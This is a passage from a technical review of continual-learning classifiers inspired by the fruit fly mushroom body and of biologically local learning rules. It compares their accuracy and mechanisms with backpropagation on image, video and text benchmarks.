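wᵢⱼ ← wᵢⱼ + βφᵢ

Here φᵢ is the unit's activity and β is the learning rate. All other weights stay the same, so learning class 20 does not change the weights of class 1. Weights cannot exceed 1, but most never reached that limit in the experiments. Below it, each class's weights are a running sum of the activity patterns of its examples, so the order of the examples does not matter.

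The perceptron works differently. It changes weights only after a mistake, and it also subtracts the example from the weights of the class it wrongly chose. Shen and colleagues proved that this can destroy old knowledge even when a linear classifier could separate the classes perfectly. The smallest useful case of their construction has four input units:

- Class 1 has the single example (1, 0, 1, 0), and its weights become (1, 0, 1, 0). The example scores 2 for class 1.
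- Class 2 has the single example (1, 1, 0, 0). Its own weights are still zero, so the perceptron mistakes it for class 1. It adds the example to the weights of class 2 and subtracts it from those of class 1, which become (0, −1, 1, 0).
- The first example now scores 1 for class 1 and 1 for class 2. The perceptron can no longer tell which class it belongs to.

Under the fly rule the weights of class 1 stay at (1, 0, 1, 0), and its example wins by 2 to 1.

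The rule works well only if examples of the same class overlap more, on average, than examples of different classes. Sparse activity helps because it reduces the overlap between inputs that are only moderately alike. For a dense random projection that leaves 5% of units active, the approximation in the paper implies that two inputs share about 74% of their active units at a similarity of 0.9 (where 1 means the same direction) and about 22% at a similarity of 0.5.

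Shen and colleagues tested the FlyModel on MNIST-20, which combines the ten digits with ten kinds of clothing, and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs. Classes arrived a few at a time, and each test covered all the classes seen so far. They compared it with networks that had layers of the same size and were trained by backpropagation with some protection against forgetting. One penalised changes to important weights, another stored old examples, and a third, with a somewhat different architecture, generated imitations of old activity. After ten classes of MNIST-20, the FlyModel's accuracy was 0.86, against 0.77 for the best of these networks and 0.19 for an unprotected network. After all 20 classes, its accuracy was at least 0.19 higher than that of the protected networks and 0.11 lower than that of a network retrained on all the classes together. By the end, its accuracy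 on an earlier task had dropped by 0.07 on average, compared with 0.24 to 0.42 for the protected networks.

Removing the inhibition step, so that all units could stay active, lowered accuracy far more than changing the readout did. Averaged over two kinds of readout, final accuracy on MNIST-20 was 0.64 with sparse activity and 0.07 without it. With sparse activity, the fly rule reached 0.75 and an ordinary readout trained by backpropagation reached 0.54. Both versions of the large layer had the same sparse connections, so the experiment supports sparse activity but does not test the effect of the number of inputs per unit. An earlier version of the work, Shen, Dasgupta and Navlakha's *Algorithmic insights on continual learning from fruit flies* (2021), gives that number as 10 of 84 features for MNIST-20 and 64 of 512 for CIFAR-100.

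The FlyModel also differs from the fly by strengthening the weights to the correct class. A fly learns to avoid an odour mainly by weakening the connections that would make it approach. With two behaviours, this has the same effect as strengthening the connections for the right one. With 20 classes, it would mean weakening 19 sets of weights for each example, which would bring back some of the interference that the additive rule avoids.

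### How Fly-CL works

A readout that adds up examples has a weakness of its own. When the features of different classes point in similar directions, the sums do too, and the scores barely distinguish the classes. Zou, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Fly-CL*, kept the fly's expansion and replaced the additive readout with ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large weights. It can discount what the classes have in common. Their program treats each batch of new classes as a task and goes through these steps:

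1. A frozen backbone, an image network whose weights no longer change, turns each image into a list of features v. The list has 768 numbers for ViT-B/16, a transformer that divides the image into patches, and 2,048 for ResNet-50, a convolutional network.
2. A fixed random matrix W computes 10,000 sums, h = Wv. Each sum uses 300 randomly chosen features, with weights drawn from a normal distribution.
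3. The program keeps the 3,000 sums that are furthest from zero and sets the rest to zero. The result is h′.
4. It adds h′h′ᵀ to a running matrix G, which records how strongly each pair of units is active together. It adds h′yᵀ to a running matrix S, which records how active each unit is for each class. Here y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.
5. It computes the readout weights C = (G + λI)⁻¹S, where I is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

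A new image goes to the class with the highest score in h′ᵀC.

The program can discard the images once it has updated G and S. G has 100 million entries regardless of the number of images, and S grows by 10,000 entries with each new class. Both are sums, so they are the same whether classes arrive one at a time or together. Apart from the choice of λ, the final readout therefore matches that of a single regression on all the data. This match explains most of Fly-CL's resistance to forgetting, and it would also hold with a dense projection or no projection.

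Choosing λ takes the most computation. Cross-validation, the usual method, fits the regression on part of the data and tests it on the rest, repeating this for every candidate value. With 10,000 units, each fit requires a large matrix calculation. Fly-CL uses generalised cross-validation, a formula that estimates the same error from one decomposition of the new task's data. The formula increases the error on the training images by more when λ leaves the regression more freedom to fit noise.

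### The same answer from a Hebbian rule

Zou and colleagues link this calculation to the brain through a rule that changes the readout weights after each example:

ΔC = η(h′yᵀ − h′ŷᵀ − λC)

In this rule, ŷ = Cᵀh′ is the readout's current output and η is a small learning rate. The first, Hebbian term strengthens a connection when its sending unit is active and a teaching signal marks the class. The second weakens the connection in proportion to the sending unit's activity and the output unit's own response, and the third makes every weight decay. A synapse could apply all three if the teaching signal reached it.

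To find where the weights settle, average the change over all examples. Since h′ŷᵀ = h′h′ᵀC, the average change is

η(S − GC − λC)

where G and S are now averages instead of totals, which only rescales λ. The change is zero when (G + λI)C = S, so the resting point is C = (G + λI)⁻¹S, the ridge solution. For a single connection with G = 2, S = 1 and λ = 0.5, the weight settles at 1/2.5 = 0.4. Below that value it tends to grow, and above it to shrink.

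The two methods share an end point but reach it differently. The average runs over examples of every class, so a synapse following the rule would need continued exposure to the old classes along with the new ones. If the classes came one after another, the weights would drift towards the resting point for the latest class, and the second term would weaken connections to older classes much as the perceptron does. Fly-CL avoids this by storing G and solving for the end point directly. G covers every pair of units, and no single synapse has access to all of it, so Fly-CL doesn't use backpropagation but doesn't learn locally either.

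### Accuracy and training time

The main comparison is with RanPAC and F-OAL, two earlier methods that also put a random projection on top of a pretrained network. RanPAC uses a dense projection with ReLU units and first tunes the backbone slightly on the first task. F-OAL updates its solution step by step as data arrive. The table gives accuracy averaged over all stages of learning, followed by training time per task, excluding the backbone's feature extraction.

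| Backbone | Images | Fly-CL | RanPAC | F-OAL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B/16 | CIFAR-100 | 93.89%, 5.4 s | 94.21%, 84.4 s | 91.96%, 57.1 s |
| ViT-B/16 | CUB-200 (bird species) | 93.84%, 0.35 s | 92.67%, 33.8 s | 91.13%, 2.0 s |
| ViT-B/16 | VTAB (50 mixed classes) | 96.54%, 0.34 s | 94.16%, 61.4 s | 94.68%, 1.0 s |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 | 84.61%, 5.3 s | 82.72%, 46.7 s | 66.63%, 71.8 s |
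| ResNet-50 | CUB-200 | 80.25%, 0.44 s | 78.72%, 54.4 s | 60.84%, 1.7 s |
| ResNet-50 | VTAB | 94.00%, 0.34 s | 92.80%, 47.9 s | 26.15%, 0.55 s |

Fly-CL was the fastest in every row and the most accurate in all but the first. Its speed advantage shrinks when feature extraction time is included. On CIFAR-100 with ViT-B/16, a task then took 19 seconds with Fly-CL and 99 seconds with RanPAC, a fivefold difference, compared with sixteenfold when feature extraction is excluded. For ResNet-50, Zou and colleagues removed RanPAC's tuning step, so those rows compare the random projections and regressions more directly. F-OAL's collapse with ResNet-50 probably comes from errors that build up over its repeated updates.

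Six other methods kept the same ViT-B/16 and trained small add-on modules by backpropagation for each new task. On CIFAR-100 they scored 87.47% to 92.96% and took 106 to 583 seconds per task after feature extraction. A closed-form readout on good features was faster and more accurate than continued training.

Accuracy averaged over all stages is higher than final accuracy for every method, because the early stages have few classes to confuse. After the last CIFAR-100 task, accuracy was 89.85% for Fly-CL and 90.83% for RanPAC. Fly-CL's accuracy on earlier tasks had fallen by about 3.8 points since it first learned them. The drop probably comes from having to distinguish each image's class from 99 others instead of nine, rather than from overwriting, since G and S lose nothing. Doubling the number of tasks, with half as many classes in each, left overall accuracy slightly higher, at 94.22%.

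### What the fly wiring contributes

The sensitivity tests do not support the idea, suggested by the name and the diagrams, that sparse wiring is responsible for these results. When Zou and colleagues varied the number of inputs per unit, accuracy rose steadily with density and fell markedly only when the number was very small. Their default is 300 inputs, while a Kenyon cell has about seven. The gap is smaller as a share of the available inputs. A Kenyon cell samples about 14% of 50 channels, while 300 inputs are 39% of the features from ViT-B/16 but only 15% of those from ResNet-50. Accuracy also rose with density on ResNet-50, so the fly's proportion was not the best one there either.

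A likely reason is that the penalty on dense wiring in the mushroom body theory applies to connections that are all excitatory. Fly-CL's weights are positive and negative in equal measure, so extra inputs have little downside except more arithmetic.

Litwin-Kumar and colleagues also held the number of connections fixed, whereas Fly-CL holds the number of units fixed. Fly-CL's three million connections could instead supply about 430,000 units with seven inputs each, but G would then have about 184 billion entries. Because the computer has to store G, it is better to use a limited number of units with many inputs each. Accuracy didn't improve much beyond 10,000 units. On CUB-200 it was 90.87% with 1,000 units, 93.84% with 10,000 and 93.90% with 20,000, and going from 10,000 to 20,000 units doubled memory use.

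Fly-CL also has much denser activity than the fly, keeping 30% of its units compared with about 5%. It keeps strongly negative sums too, which have no equivalent in a Kenyon cell because a neuron cannot fire at a negative rate. Moderate sparseness did help here, with accuracy highest over a broad middle range. Accuracy fell when the program kept too few units and lost information, or kept too many and let in noise.

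Timings on CUB-200 separate the sparse projection from the other changes. Zou and colleagues measured each training step in a straightforward version and in the optimised one:

| Step | Straightforward version | Fly-CL | Time saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random projection | 0.22 s | 0.08 s | 0.14 s |
| Choosing λ | 7.34 s | 0.14 s | 7.20 s |
| Solving the regression | 0.20 s | 0.10 s | 0.10 s |

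The regression accounts for 98% of the time saved. The sparse projection uses 300 inputs instead of 768, which should make it about 2.6 times faster, and it ran 2.75 times faster. With everything else optimised, a dense projection would lengthen the training step from about 0.32 to 0.46 seconds. Feature extraction takes roughly another four seconds. Sparse activity saves a similar amount of time when the program classifies new images, cutting the comparison step from 0.21 to 0.08 seconds.

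The scaling of the input images mattered more than most of these choices. On CIFAR-100 with ViT-B/16, Fly-CL scored 93.89% when pixel values ran from −1 to 1 and 87.87% with another common scaling. This six-point difference is far larger than the gap between Fly-CL and RanPAC, but it does not bias the comparison because Zou and colleagues used the same scaling for all the methods.

### The frozen backbone

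None of these classifiers learns its own visual features. Fly-CL uses a ViT-B/16 backbone trained by backpropagation on ImageNet-21K, a collection of labelled photographs in about 21,000 categories, and then on a 1,000-class subset. The method avoids backpropagation only when it adds classes. Many of the "new" classes in CIFAR-100 are everyday animals and objects of kinds the backbone had already learned to distinguish.

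Changing the backbone affects the score much more than changing the method on top of it. On CIFAR-100, Fly-CL scores 84.61% with ResNet-50, 93.89% with ViT-B/16, and 95.06% with the vision part of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a larger model that handles images and text. On the bird images, switching from ResNet-50 to ViT-B/16 raises the score by more than 13 points.

Frozen features also limit accuracy, as Li, Zou and colleagues (2026) report in *Enhancing Pretrained Model-based Continual Representation Learning via Guided Random Projection*. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects, a linear readout trained on all the classes at once reached 67.23% on frozen ViT-B/16 features, while training the whole network on all the classes reached 83.67%. The 16-point difference is the accuracy lost by leaving the features unchanged when the images look unlike those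 the backbone learned from. RanPAC tunes on the first task to try to recover some of it.

Shen and colleagues state that they took good features as given and studied only how to attach labels to them. They suggest that the brain may also produce features and attach labels in different layers. The mushroom body likewise receives odour signals that earlier circuits have cleaned and normalised.

### Random routing

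*FlyPrompt* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the fixed random layer in a system that still trains by backpropagation. Its setting is harder because the data arrive only once and a class may come back in a later task. For each task, the system trains an expert, which consists of a prompt (a small set of extra input vectors that steer the frozen transformer) and its own output weights. At test time, it has to choose an expert without information about which task an image belongs to.

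FlyPrompt makes this choice with random expansion. It multiplies the backbone's features by a random matrix, applies ReLU, and accumulates two matrices as Fly-CL does, with the expert's number in place of the class label. Ridge regression then scores each expert. The random matrix is dense and its weights have both signs, so about half the units are active for any image. FlyPrompt therefore keeps the fly circuit's expansion but not its sparse wiring or strong inhibition. The accompanying theory doesn't require sparse connections either. One term in its error bound shrinks as one over the square root of the number of random units, so quadrupling the units halves that term.

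FlyPrompt also borrows from the fly's memory, in which different types of Kenyon cell support short-, medium- and long-term storage. It keeps several running averages of each expert's output weights, some of which follow recent data closely while others change slowly. Yan and colleagues report that the whole system improves on the best earlier methods by up to 11.23% on CIFAR-100, 12.43% on ImageNet-R and 7.62% on CUB-200. Earlier methods still did poorly when Yan and colleagues gave them the correct expert for every image, so better routing alone would not have been enough.

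### Guided projections

Li and colleagues question the use of purely random units, which may respond to features that do not matter for the images at hand. The usual remedy is to add thousands more units, but this makes the regression slow and numerically unstable. Their method instead uses the first task's data to choose which random units to include. It draws several blocks of units, checks how much each block would reduce the remaining classification error, and adds the best block that passes a threshold. If none passes, it draws weights from a different range and tries again. Once the error is small enough, it freezes the layer, and later tasks change only the readout.

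To isolate the effect of selection, Li and colleagues gave each kind of layer 10,000 units and left the backbone untouched. They also tested an older, stricter selection rule that adds one unit at a time. These are the final accuracies on four difficult image collections of 200 to 300 classes each:

| Images | Purely random | Strict selection | Li and colleagues' selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
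| ImageNet-R | 63.00% | 64.78% | 70.09% |
| ImageNet-A | 47.31% | 44.85% | 53.63% |
| ObjectNet | 55.91% | 55.46% | 59.61% |
| OmniBenchmark | 74.91% | 71.43% | 77.99% |

The new rule beat random units by three to seven points. The strict rule did worse than random on three of the four collections, probably because the units it selected fitted the first task too closely to be of much use for later ones. Random units aren't specialised for any task, which helps when the next classes are unknown.

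Each guided unit takes input from every feature, so these gains are consistent with the finding that adapting input weights helps only when each unit has many inputs. The gains are harder to compare with Fly-CL's results because Li and colleagues tested their full method against RanPAC and several other random-projection methods, but not against Fly-CL. Their purely random layer needed a much heavier penalty on large weights to remain stable, which made it underfit. Fly-CL chooses its penalty separately for each task, so guided units might lose part of their advantage over a random layer with a better-chosen penalty.

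## Learning rules that use only local signals

The fly-inspired classifiers avoid backpropagation by training only their last layer, on features from a frozen backbone. A brain has to train its early layers as well, using only the signals that reach each synapse. Researchers have proposed rules for this since the late 1980s, but for a long time these rules did poorly on large collections of photographs. The best of them now come within two points of backpropagation on such collections, mainly because they compute nearly the same weight changes by a different method.

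### Why neurons cannot easily run backpropagation

In backpropagation, every neuron gets an error signal δ, which gives the direction and size of the change in its summed input that would lower the loss. The table compares the resulting weight update with a plain Hebbian update and with feedback alignment, a 2016 alternative to backpropagation. Neuron i sends its activity xᵢ to neuron j, whose activity is yⱼ, and η is the learning rate. The slope f′ᵢ of neuron i's activation function is 1 for an active ReLU neuron and 0 for a silent one.

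| Rule | Change in the weight wᵢⱼ | Error signal for neuron i |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hebbian | η xᵢ yⱼ | none |
| Backpropagation | η xᵢ δⱼ | δᵢ = f′ᵢ × (sum over j of wᵢⱼ δⱼ) |
| Feedback alignment | η xᵢ δⱼ | δᵢ = f′ᵢ × (sum over j of bᵢⱼ δⱼ), with fixed random bᵢⱼ |

Suppose an active neuron feeds two others through weights of 0.5 and 1, and those two neurons have error signals of +0.2 and −0.4. Backpropagation gives the first neuron an error signal of 0.5 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.4 = −0.3, so it should become less active.

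The weight change is nearly local, since it multiplies the sender's activity by a signal at the receiver. The difficulty is getting the right δ to each neuron. Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, single out two serious objections. First, the sum for δᵢ uses the forward weights, but a synapse carries signals in only one direction, so the brain would need a second set of connections running backwards, with strengths that match the forward ones throughout learning. This is the weight transport problem. Second, the error signals have to travel through the network without changing the neurons' activity, which is unlike any known feedback in the brain. They can also be negative, but a neuron cannot fire at a negative rate.

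The Hebbian update has none of these problems, but it doesn't depend on whether the network's answer was right. It can pick up patterns that occur often, which are not always the patterns that tell classes apart.

Feedback alignment avoids weight transport by sending errors back through random weights instead of copies of the forward weights. With random feedback weights of 0.9 and 0.2, the neuron in the example would get a signal of 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.4 = +0.1, which has the wrong sign. The method can work anyway because the forward weights tend to come into rough agreement with the feedback weights during training, which makes the signals useful. It still needs a separate pathway for signed errors.

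Target propagation, another alternative, sends back desired activities instead of errors. A second set of connections learns to approximately invert each layer, which lets it translate a desired output into a desired activity for the layer below. Each layer then changes its weights to bring its activity closer to its target.

### The 2018 scaling test

Bartunov and colleagues tested feedback alignment and several versions of target propagation on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the 1,000-class version of ImageNet. They used fully connected networks and locally connected ones, in which each neuron saw only a small patch of the image. Unlike convolutional networks, which reuse the same weights at every position, locally connected networks give neurons at different positions their own weights. Reusing weights would require many real neurons to keep their synapses exactly equal.

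On MNIST, all the target propagation methods did slightly worse than backpropagation, and on CIFAR-10 the gap was wider. One version of target propagation roughly matched backpropagation in fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, but switching to local connections improved it only a little. Feedback alignment did well on both datasets except in the locally connected CIFAR-10 network. Bartunov and colleagues tried 60 random hyperparameter settings for each method and found that backpropagation was the least sensitive to the choice and target propagation the most.

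The local methods failed on ImageNet. Top-1 error is the share of test images for which the network's first guess is wrong, and top-5 error is the share for which all of its first five guesses are wrong. Random guessing gives a top-1 error of 99.9%.

| Method | Network | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backpropagation | Convolutional | 63.93% | 40.17% |
| Backpropagation | Locally connected | 71.43% | 49.07% |
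| Feedback alignment | Locally connected | 93.08% | 82.54% |
| Target propagation, best version | Locally connected | 98.34% | 94.56% |

Storing separate weights for every position takes a lot of memory, so Bartunov and colleagues had to cut the number of channels in the locally connected network. Even backpropagation did poorly in this small network by the standards of the time. The fair comparison is therefore among the three locally connected rows, where feedback alignment was almost 22 points behind.

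*Biologically-plausible learning algorithms can scale to large datasets* (2018), a reply from the same year, was more hopeful. It tested sign-symmetry, in which the feedback weights share the signs of the forward weights but not their sizes. On ImageNet, sign-symmetry came close to backpropagation and beat feedback alignment by a wide margin. The reply attributes the difference from the earlier results to the sign information, to its use of standard convolutional networks instead of locally connected ones, and to training the last layer by backpropagation. So some of the gap in the earlier test came from the architecture, but the reply's networks were also less like a brain.

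### Predictive coding on full-size ImageNet

Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026), in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, took another local method, predictive coding, to the full-size ImageNet collection. In predictive coding, each layer's activity is compared with a prediction computed from the layer below, and learning reduces the mismatch. Kerjan and colleagues write the total mismatch as an energy:

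E = ½ × (sum over layers k of ‖hₖ − fₖ(hₖ₋₁)‖²)

Here hₖ is the activity of layer k and fₖ is the ordinary computation of that layer from the one below. Training on one image goes as follows:

1. The network makes an ordinary forward pass. Every layer then equals its prediction, so the energy is zero.
2. The training program adds the loss, multiplied by a small number β, to the energy. This nudges the output slightly towards the correct answer if β is positive and away from it if β is negative.
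3. All the layers adjust their activity to lower the total. Each responds only to its own mismatch and that of the layer above, so the nudge travels down one layer per round, and about as many rounds as there are layers are enough.
4. Each weight changes in proportion to the activity below it and the mismatch above it, divided by β.

As β approaches zero, this update approaches the backpropagation update. The most accurate version runs steps 2 to 4 once with +β and once with −β, then averages the two updates.

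With a 10-layer convolutional network, this version reached a top-1 error of 33.81% on ImageNet, compared with 32.35% for the same network trained by backpropagation. The top-5 errors were 13.23% and 12.20%. A simpler version, which uses one nudge with a random sign, had a top-1 error of 34.73%. Earlier predictive coding networks of this type had scaled only to Tiny ImageNet, where the best had a top-1 error of 44.69%. Tiny ImageNet has 100,000 small images in 200 classes, while ImageNet has 1.28 million larger images.

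The remaining gap of 1.5 points is small, but it gives little evidence about whether a brain could learn this way. The method needs no separate backward pass, because errors change the activity of the neurons. But in step 3, the mismatch in one layer reaches the layer below through the forward weights run in reverse, so the method still relies on weight transport. It also uses signed mismatches and shares weights across the image. Kerjan and colleagues note that comparing two nudged states is hard to justify from neuroscience too. They wanted to find out whether this kind of training scales, mainly for use in training analog hardware.

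Kerjan and colleagues cite a much deeper predictive coding network, with up to 128 layers, that learned two easier tasks, MNIST and a similar set of clothing images. Liu, Yang and Zou (2026), in *SAL*, used a modified form of feedback alignment to train networks with up to 128 layers and up to a billion parameters. Each layer holds several sets of weights and sends each image through just one set, so different kinds of image interfere less with each other. All ten of their image datasets were greyscale, and most had very small images.

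SAL beat backpropagation on nine of the ten datasets in a test of two-layer networks, but the baseline was weak. On Digits, a set of 1,797 images of 8 × 8 pixels, backpropagation reached 38.53% accuracy and SAL 71.63%. Simple classifiers usually exceed 90% on this set. Both networks trained for 25 epochs with a learning rate of 0.0001. With so few images, that amounts to fewer than 3,000 tiny updates, so the backpropagation network had probably barely started to learn. The best SAL network also had 16 times as many weights in its first layer.

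### Paired on and off channels

None of these methods obeys Dale's principle. In *Learning in Deep Networks under Dale's Constraint*, Abel and Ullman (2026) designed a network that does and proved that its local rule can give exactly the backpropagation update.

They build it from a small circuit that replaces one ordinary neuron. The circuit has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, neither of which can be negative, and two outputs:

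y⁺ = max(x₁ − x₂ − θ, 0)
y⁻ = max(x₂ − x₁ − θ, 0)

Each input excites one output directly and suppresses the other through an inhibitory neuron. The threshold θ was zero in the experiments, so with x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.4, the on channel y⁺ has an activity of 0.3 and the off channel y⁻ is silent. If the inputs are swapped, the off channel has an activity of 0.3 and the on channel is silent. The two channels can therefore represent +0.3 or −0.3 even though no neuron has a negative activity. All connections from one circuit to the next are excitatory, and learning changes their size but not their sign.

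Feedback works on the same principle. Each error signal δ becomes two non-negative activities, one that strengthens synapses and one that weakens them, and each travels down through its own connections. A weight then changes by

Δwᵢⱼ = η xᵢ (δ⁺ⱼ − δ⁻ⱼ)

In the earlier example, the errors of +0.2 and −0.4 become the pairs (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.4). The strengthening stream delivers 0.5 × 0.2 + 1 × 0 = 0.1 to the neuron below, and the weakening stream delivers 0.5 × 0 + 1 × 0.4 = 0.4. The difference is −0.3, the same value as in backpropagation.

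The proof repeats this step layer by layer. At the output, the two streams start as the positive and negative parts of the true error, so their difference is correct. If the difference is correct in one layer and both streams pass through the same weights as the forward signal, it is also correct in the layer below, because subtracting before or after multiplying by the same weight gives the same result. Connections from the forward circuit switch off feedback to silent channels, which accounts for the slope f′. Where a forward signal passes through an inhibitory neuron, the feedback crosses from one stream to the other.

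The condition about weights is the weight transport problem again. Abel and Ullman deal with it by applying the same local update to matching forward and feedback synapses, so pathways that start out equal stay equal. In their tests on CIFAR-10 with two hidden layers, accuracy was 56.48% when the pathways started equal, 56.39% when they started with small random differences, and only 41.71% when they started out unrelated. The rule preserves alignment but does not produce it quickly, so a brain would need some other process to set it up. Abel and Ullman suggest that starting with weights close to zero would be enough.

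#### The Tiny ImageNet result and its baseline

On Tiny ImageNet, the local rule did better than backpropagation in ordinary networks. All the networks had five convolutional layers and a linear classifier, and Abel and Ullman averaged the results over five runs. They give the number of channels in each layer, so readers can calculate the number of forward weights in the convolutional layers.

| Network | Forward weights | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
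| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary ReLU, backpropagation | 2.25 million | 35.58% | 60.69% |
| Ordinary ReLU, double width, backpropagation | 9.00 million | 37.10% | 62.64% |
| On-off channels, local rule | 9.01 million | 42.31% | 67.70% |

The double-width network is therefore a fair control, with as many neurons and almost exactly as many forward weights as the on-off network. It does 5.2 points worse than the on-off network, and the narrow network, with a quarter of the weights, does 6.7 points worse. The two inputs of a circuit matter only through their difference, so each pair of filters acts as one filter with positive and negative weights. The on-off network therefore has about half as many effective weights as stored weights. Counting the two feedback pathways, however, triples the total.

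The gain probably comes from the architecture, not the learning rule. In the smaller tests, Abel and Ullman also trained the on-off network by ordinary backpropagation. On CIFAR-10 it reached 56.43%, which matches the local rule to within the variation between runs, as the proof predicts. An ordinary ReLU neuron discards everything below its threshold, whereas the on-off pair keeps both halves. The learned filters show this, with one channel responding to an edge and the other to the reversed edge. Abel and Ullman did not run backpropagation on the on-off network for Tiny ImageNet, so attributing the gain there to the architecture is an inference.

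For comparison, Abel and Ullman list results that other groups had reported on Tiny ImageNet. A forward-only method, which trains each layer on its own objective without a backward pass, reached 35.7% top-1 accuracy with a similar network, the same as Abel and Ullman's narrow network trained by backpropagation. Direct feedback alignment, which sends the output error straight to every layer through random weights, reached 32.1%. A Hebbian method reached 37.0% top-5 accuracy, far below the narrow network's 60.69%.

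### Hebbian learning with few, positive connections

Hebbian rules need the least feedback, and it costs them the most accuracy on hard tasks. They can also produce sparse connectivity without being told to. Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch (2026), in *Guiding Sparse Neural Networks with Neurobiological Principles to Elicit Biologically Plausible Representations*, trained the hidden layers of small networks with an extended Hebbian rule:

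Δwᵢⱼ = η yⱼ (xᵢ − sum over k of yₖ wᵢₖ)

The sum is the part of input i that the whole layer already accounts for. Once the layer fully accounts for an input, its weights stop growing, and neurons that would otherwise learn the same feature are pushed towards different ones. The rule is less strictly local than the plain one, because the sum covers all the sending neuron's synapses, and that neuron would have to collect it and send it back to its terminals. A related rule with a teaching signal settles at the ridge solution that Fly-CL computes directly.

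After every update the program sets negative weights to zero, so the network is purely excitatory. The output layer combines a Hebbian rule with trial and error. It makes small random changes to the weights and adjusts them in the direction of the changes that lowered the error.

Training with the Hebbian rule and a ban on negative weights left about 90% of the weights at zero. Backpropagation with the same ban also left about 90% at zero, so the sparsity comes from the ban rather than the Hebbian rule.

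The ban also lowers accuracy. With one hidden layer and an output layer trained by backpropagation, the Hebbian network fell from 97.45% to 94.20% on MNIST, while a network trained entirely by backpropagation fell from 98.26% to 94.47%. On CIFAR-10, the Hebbian network fell from 46.07% to 33.98% and the backpropagation network from 55.27% to 36.28%. With the more brain-like output layer, the Hebbian network reached 90.77% on MNIST.

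The network uses ReLU throughout, so ordinary threshold units don't explain these losses. An older Hebbian rule, from Krotov and Hopfield, does depend on unusual activation functions. It scored 98.54% on MNIST, slightly above backpropagation, with steep power-law functions tuned by hand for each layer, but only 92.56% with ReLU.

The Hebbian rule did better than backpropagation in deep excitatory networks, which have no negative weights. With ten layers, it reached 91.33% accuracy on MNIST, while backpropagation reached 11.35%, little better than guessing. Inoue and colleagues attribute the failure to vanishing gradients, in which the error signal shrinks at each layer as it travels back from the output. When negative weights were allowed, backpropagation handled extra depth easily.

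### Accuracy against the cost of information

In a July 2026 follow-up, *Constrained Hebbian Learning Supports Efficient Representational Allocation under Structural Constraints* (Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch, 2026), the same group asked whether Hebbian learning makes better use of limited connections. Brains spend much of their energy maintaining synapses, which should favour compact representations.

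Inoue and colleagues used three collections of short video clips with sound: AVE (4,143 clips in 28 classes), Kinetics-Sounds (about 24,000 in 30) and VGGSound100 (60,000 in 100). Two frozen pretrained networks turned each clip into 1,536 numbers. The researchers then trained networks with one or five hidden layers on these numbers, using the Hebbian rule, backpropagation or target propagation. After 500 epochs they removed the smallest weights until about 10% remained.

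To measure cost, they attached a noisy layer to the last hidden layer and trained only that layer and a new classifier, with a penalty on the amount of information passing through. The cost is the information that the noisy layer keeps about the hidden layer, divided by the information it keeps about the correct class. A cost of 20 means that the network holds 20 units of information for each useful one. Here are the accuracies and costs for five hidden layers:

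| Clips | Backpropagation | Target propagation | Hebbian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AVE | 54.2%, 344 | 52.9%, 161 | 58.9%, 22 |
| Kinetics-Sounds | 62.0%, 202 | 63.8%, 89 | 60.1%, 23 |
| VGGSound100 | 59.1%, 189 | 57.2%, 101 | 56.9%, 21 |

Across all the matched settings, backpropagation used 5.4 times the resources of the Hebbian rule, and target propagation used 6.7 times. With one hidden layer, the Hebbian network's accuracy was seven points below backpropagation's on AVE, seven above on Kinetics-Sounds and two below on VGGSound100. The Hebbian network's win on AVE with five layers depends on the pruning. Backpropagation reached 62.5% there without pruning, and Inoue and colleagues did not retrain the hidden layers after removing weights, which is the usual way to recover lost accuracy. The Hebbian networks lost little accuracy because most of their weights were already near zero.

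Their own control experiments weaken the case for a special Hebbian efficiency:

- Backpropagation with a ban on negative weights had costs of 18 to 22 with one hidden layer, about the same as the Hebbian rule's 12 to 21. With five layers it failed to learn.
- An older, dense Hebbian rule had a cost of 20 on VGGSound100 and an accuracy of 61.3%, better than the sparse one.
- Principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions of variation, followed by the same readout, reached 67.8% on VGGSound100. That is higher than any of the trained networks, at a cost of 335. Most of the ability to recognise the clips evidently came from the frozen features.
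- On MNIST, with no pretrained features, the Hebbian rule had both a lower accuracy than backpropagation (91.7% against 96.5%) and a higher cost (12.1 against 9.3).

Inoue and colleagues describe their cost measure as a proxy for comparing learning rules, not as an estimate of energy use. They also did not measure any reduction in computation, because the networks were dense during training.

### Forgetting and learning from few examples

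A less accurate local rule might still be useful if it forgot less or learned from fewer examples. The FlyModel forgot much less than networks trained by backpropagation with protection against forgetting, but it learns only one layer, on fixed features, and its sparse activity contributed more to this result than its learning rule.

The same doubt applies to *The Art of Not Forgetting* (Atmuri and Bhogarajula, 2026), which tested a local system on language. The system learned to predict the next byte of text in 15 subject areas, one after another. Its first stage turns each pair of bytes into a sparse code through fixed random weights. A memory then stores codes and retrieves similar ones, and a linear readout learns from its own prediction error. No error signal goes back to the earlier stages. The paper compared this system with a transformer (the standard design for language models) that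 had the same number of parameters and a penalty on changes to weights that mattered for earlier areas.

The local system forgot considerably less across three random starts and different orders of the subject areas. It also predicted text much less accurately than the transformer, which makes the result harder to interpret, because a model that learns less about each subject has less to forget. It gave no benefit on a continual-learning version of MNIST. Atmuri and Bhogarajula combined sparse codes, a memory and a local rule, and say that further work has to separate the effects of these three components.

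In theory, predictive coding might learn more from each example than backpropagation does. In a deep network without activation functions, a small backpropagation step in one layer moves the output by an amount proportional to AAᵀr, where r is the list of remaining errors, one per output, and A is the product of all the weights above that layer. If those weights double one component of a signal and halve another, the step multiplies the first component of the error by 4 and the second by 0.25. The output then corrects the first component 16 times as fast as the second instead of moving straight toward the target. *Understanding Sample Efficiency in Predictive Coding* (2026) finds that predictive coding reduces this imbalance, and that it does so by the same mechanism in networks with skip connections, where signals can bypass layers. The analysis covers only networks without activation functions.

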